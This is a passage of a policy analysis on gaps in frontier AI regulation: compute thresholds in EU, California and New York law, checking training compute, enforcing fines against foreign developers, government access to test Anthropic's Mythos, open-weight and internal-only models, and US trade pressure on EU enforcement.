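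The Commission has some excuse for being slower, since its power to fine began 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. It also has few staff for the work, though it has proposed adding 38 posts to the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even so, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares before the powers took effect that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". The six months end in early February 2027.

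The RubyGems incident may be a simpler test of the reporting duty than the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, and a developer could object to a fine for conduct that ended before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. OpenAI had still filed no formal report on RubyGems in mid-September, more than six weeks after that date. The Commission would have to establish what the agents did there and that it was serious enough to report. A decision, even with a small fine or none, would make it clearer to every developer when it has to report an incident to the Commission.

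## Developers and models that the rules do not reach

The reporting duties at issue in OpenAI's incidents apply only to models that a law covers. New York and California cover a model based on how much computing a company used to train it, and in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year fell below both states' threshold. A model can also be out of reach because its developer has no assets or business in the country to lose, because thousands of people have already downloaded it, or because the company never releases it.

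### Models below the threshold

The two states' threshold of 10^26 training operations is ten times the EU's. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models. Epoch estimated that three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) were above 10^26 operations and about fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the EU's heaviest duties covered about six times as many models as the state laws did.

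| | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Later training | Counts | Counts |
| Smaller but dangerous models | Commission can designate them | Not covered |
| Duty to report the computing figure | Yes, to the Commission | None in either statute |

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so these models stay below 10^26 even when later training is counted.

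The consequences for a model below the compute threshold depend on whether its developer also has a larger one. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts training, a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. Its transparency and incident-reporting duties then cover only its frontier models, though the law encourages incident reports for smaller ones. A company with no model above the threshold is not a frontier developer, even if it earns $30 billion a year.

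Anthropic probably has a larger model. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable exceeding 10^26 operations. If they do, SB 53 applies to Anthropic, but for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, the company would have no duty to report a serious incident. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, so the gap may have made little difference so far. If it stopped publishing them, though, California could not use SB 53 to punish it.

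Computing power is also only a rough guide to a model's ability. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, one of the three models on Epoch's list, scored 137 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, while OpenAI's o3, which is not on the list, scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In his veto of SB 1047, quoted by CSIS, Governor Newsom had similarly warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". SB 53 nevertheless kept a fixed threshold. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General propose covering smaller developers, but the legislature would have had to approve the change.

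The EU can act faster because the Commission may designate a model by its own decision, and the duties apply as soon as the developer learns of the designation. But officials first have to notice the model, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to tell them about it.

### How later training counts

California counts the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". New York also counts more than the original run, according to IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) go into more detail and give a formula for a common type of language model:

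C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (pieces of text) used in training. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^25 operations. It would be well above the EU's threshold and just below the states'. If the developer then spent another 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26, and the model would become a frontier model in California.

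A developer can stay below the threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers. The Commission counts the computing used to generate private training data, including answers that the developer throws away, but not the computing used to train the large model. SB 53 does not mention distillation. An earlier version of the RAISE Act in New York's legislature covered distilled models costing at least $5 million, but CSIS notes that the final text dropped this provision. The hypothetical developer could therefore train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keep it in-house, and sell a distilled version trained with 4 × 10^25. The state laws would cover the large model but not the distilled one that customers use.

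### Who can check the figure

Outsiders cannot easily confirm whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. The Commission's guidelines also allow an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed the developer achieved. Suppose an inspector knew that a developer had run 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days. At 40 percent of peak speed, the run would total about 8.5 × 10^25 operations, and at 50 percent about 1.07 × 10^26. California's threshold lies between those totals, so the inspector could not tell whether the state's law applied without knowing the share of peak speed achieved, which is recorded in the developer's own logs.

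Informed guesses can be off by more than that. Nesov first estimated that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, but concluded after Kaplan's statement that several of them had used less than a third as many.

In Europe, the developer has to estimate the total training compute before it starts the main training run. If the estimate passes the threshold, it must send the Commission the figure, to two significant digits, and explain the method. The guidelines accept an error of up to 30 percent, so a developer could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that took 1.1 × 10^25. This margin matters little for frontier models, which are usually far above the EU's threshold. The Commission can also demand the records and fine a company for a misleading answer, although the AI Office has few people to examine them. In California, a company that believes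 it is below the threshold files nothing, and the Attorney General would need some other reason to ask.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. Outsiders with access to a finished model could repeat a test of what it can do, but that test would be more complicated and nobody would know the result before training.

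The laboratories have proposed measures other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but pointed out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A legal threshold based on it would therefore treat o3 and GPT-4.5 even less sensibly than a compute threshold does. Anthropic prefers to combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can escape monitoring and how much of the work on new systems AI does. A regulator would need outside evaluators for all of these measures. Using compute to decide which developers must notify the regulator, and capability tests to decide which have the heavier duties, would probably work better than using either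 alone.

### What a foreign developer has to lose

The EU and New York both apply their laws to companies based elsewhere, and the EU AI Act's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* requires a foreign provider to appoint a local representative before it offers a model in the EU. Regulators may still have difficulty collecting fines from these companies.

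A company with no assets in a territory can ignore a fine and give up its customers there. A developer interested only in money will pay a fine F only if

F < V + A,

where V is what continued access to the market is worth to it and A is the value of the assets that officials could seize. If the hypothetical developer earned a quarter of its $30 billion from the EU, it would pay even the maximum fine of $900 million to keep $7.5 billion a year in sales. Now suppose that a smaller foreign laboratory earns $2 billion worldwide but expects only $10 million in future profit from the EU and owns nothing there. Its maximum fine would be $60 million, but it would leave before paying more than $10 million. The representative gives officials someone to write to, but the fine falls on the provider, so it doesn't fill the gap.

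A foreign developer's model can also reach Europe inside another company's product. If the developer supplies the model to a company outside the EU that builds it into an app sold in the EU, the European Commission normally treats the developer as the model's provider. The developer can avoid this by excluding use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The duties then pass to the company that sells the app, which may know very little about how the developer trained the model. Officials can take action against that company, but it could not properly evaluate a frontier model or make it safer.

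### Withholding a model instead of complying

Companies have kept AI products out of Europe because of its rules. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not offer the EU its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its main concern was data-protection law. That September, the Llama 3.2 license withheld rights to the multimodal versions from people living in the EU and companies based there. Apple delayed Apple Intelligence in the EU in 2024, citing competition rules, and brought it to European iPhones in April 2025.

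A developer that withdraws from a market can also comply later and return. In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later with an age check and clearer privacy information.

None of these disputes was about a safety duty for frontier models, so they are only a loose guide to how developers would respond to one. But they suggest that large companies will tolerate months without a product in Europe and will rarely give up the market. A safety regulator may find a withheld model acceptable, since Europeans are not using a model whose developer would not meet the rules. But hackers elsewhere could still use it against European hospitals and banks, which could not use it for defense.

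### Who got to test Mythos

Several governments wanted to test Anthropic's Mythos in 2026 for that reason. Britain's AISI had tested it by April. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had learned in talks how the model worked but had no direct access to it, The Decoder reported. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would not say whether it was in contact with Anthropic.

Washington opposed wider access because of security concerns, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted in the article, suggested that Anthropic might also want to use only the best outside testers and minimize the risk of a leak. He thought AISI had a proven track record, while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity".

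Anthropic later offered the EU access to Mythos, which would have been the first expansion beyond the United States and Britain, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*. The export-control order of 12 June then cut ENISA off, but some early testers, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept access to a preview version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). The approved organizations that regained access in late June were American, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026).

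ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, after negotiations over access, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The delay was three months, according to the headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

By then Britain had lost some of its advantage. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, without letting AISI test it first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The copyright campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that an institute that relies on companies volunteering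 "has no teeth". But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so Anthropic's refusal may have been a one-off decision rather than a new policy.

AISI's reputation explains Britain's head start better than legal powers do, and American policy better explains what happened in June and July. Legal powers explain little of this history. The Commission gained the power to compel access on 2 August, five weeks before the reports that ENISA was testing the model. That power may have strengthened the EU's position in the negotiations, but ENISA does not hold it, and the Commission had announced no formal evaluation. The United States had also withdrawn its order by then, which removed the most obvious obstacle.

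Neither explains why AISI missed Mythos 5.1. A statutory right of access might have helped, depending on how Parliament wrote it. A law that made access a condition of selling a model in Britain would not have applied to Mythos 5.1 if Anthropic had no British partner for it. A power to test models that could harm people in Britain would cover that case in law, but would be hard to enforce against a company that could keep the model in California.

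### Copies that nobody can recall

Powers to remove a model from the market depend on the developer still controlling it, and the developer loses that control once it releases the weights. Suppose 50,000 people download a model before the Commission orders a recall, and 99 percent of them delete it. The other 500 still have working copies and can pass them on. People who wanted the model for an attack are the least likely to delete it.

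The recall would also cost the developer less than recalling a closed model would, because the developer was already giving the weights away. It might lose revenue from its own paid service, but customers could move to another company running the same model.

The companies that distribute an open model are often easier to find than its developer, but they have few duties. When a developer uploads a model to an online repository, the European Commission treats the developer, not the repository, as the provider. A European company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, which few can afford. In New York, companies that only host or license other developers' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. A local company could therefore sell access to a foreign open-weight model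 without filing anything under the RAISE Act, while the developer that has the duties might have no presence in the state.

Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that cheap Chinese open-weight models could become embedded in the British economy. The committee wants safeguards before an irreversible release, and to cover these models, those safeguards would have to bind developers abroad.

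### Models that stay inside the company

A recall order has even less effect on a model with no customers. If the hypothetical developer used its strongest model only to write code and run experiments, a ban on selling it would not reduce the company's revenue or stop the model from speeding up its research.

| | Open weights | Models used only in-house |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fewer duties, unless the model poses systemic risk | Covered in some cases, in the Commission's view |
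| California's SB 53 | Making a model available for copying counts as deployment | Framework must cover the risks, and large developers send summaries to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | No separate duties for hosts | Large developers send summaries to the state |
| China's filing rules | Cover services offered to the public in China | Exempt |

The European Commission considers a model on the market if its developer uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that approves loan applications would qualify. A model that designs experiments for its successor is much harder to classify, because the developer could call this research, which the Act exempts before a model reaches the market. The Commission's guidelines say that a model's lifecycle starts with its main training run, so a developer that plans to sell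 the model has to manage its risks from then on. But a company that has not decided whether to sell could argue that the duties have not begun.

California deals with internal use more directly. As in New York, large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but California lets the company choose any "reasonable schedule". The incident reporting form must also include a question about whether internal use was involved. These duties apply only above 10^26 operations. The state receives the company's summary but not the model, so if the company assesses the risk badly, officials will receive a summary of that bad assessment.

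### Trade threats and the reach of European rules

A regulator can also hesitate because another government would retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened additional tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. That December, after the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the US Trade Representative warned that the United States could impose fees or restrictions on European service companies, and named several, including the French AI developer Mistral. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the act, from entering the country.

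These disputes were about taxes, online platforms and competition, but the same threat would also give the Commission a reason not to fine an AI developer. Suppose fining the hypothetical developer $900 million raised the chance of a tariff by 10 percentage points, and the tariff would cost European exporters $10 billion. The fine would then add $1 billion to exporters' expected costs, more than it would bring in. The Commission might still go ahead, because a fine is meant to deter other breaches and giving in could invite further threats. But exporters who had nothing to do with AI would have a reason to lobby against the fine.

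The evidence on whether such pressure works is mixed. The Commission fined X despite the August threat, and it has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Outsiders cannot see which cases the Commission decided not to open.

Europe's dependence on American technology gives the US government another form of leverage. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an Epoch AI figure cited by Fortune (2026), and the June order showed that the US government could cut Europeans off from a model in an evening. Before recalling an American model, the Commission would have to consider whether European companies might lose access to others in return. The EU is also seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. According to Financial Times reporting that Uuk summarizes, it had failed to win Trump over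 but saw a new opening after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

Supporters of strict rules often argue that companies will follow them everywhere, because building one compliant product is cheaper than building a different one for each market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". Frontier AI laws have become more alike.

CSIS doubts that Europe caused this. President Biden's 2023 executive order supplied the compute threshold that most state bills adopted and that EU negotiators used as a benchmark. Many people worked on several of the texts. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code, while Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another and co-wrote California's report on frontier AI policy. The same few companies lobbied on all of the texts.

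Whether a rule has effects outside its jurisdiction probably depends on what it requires. If a developer spends a month testing a model to satisfy the EU, customers in Texas who use the same model benefit too. Incident reports don't carry over like this. The Code sets deadlines of two days for reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, but a company that reports to Brussels need not send the same report to California, where the event may not count as an incident. Access to models carries over least, as the different treatment of Meta's European users and of the agencies that asked for Mythos shows.
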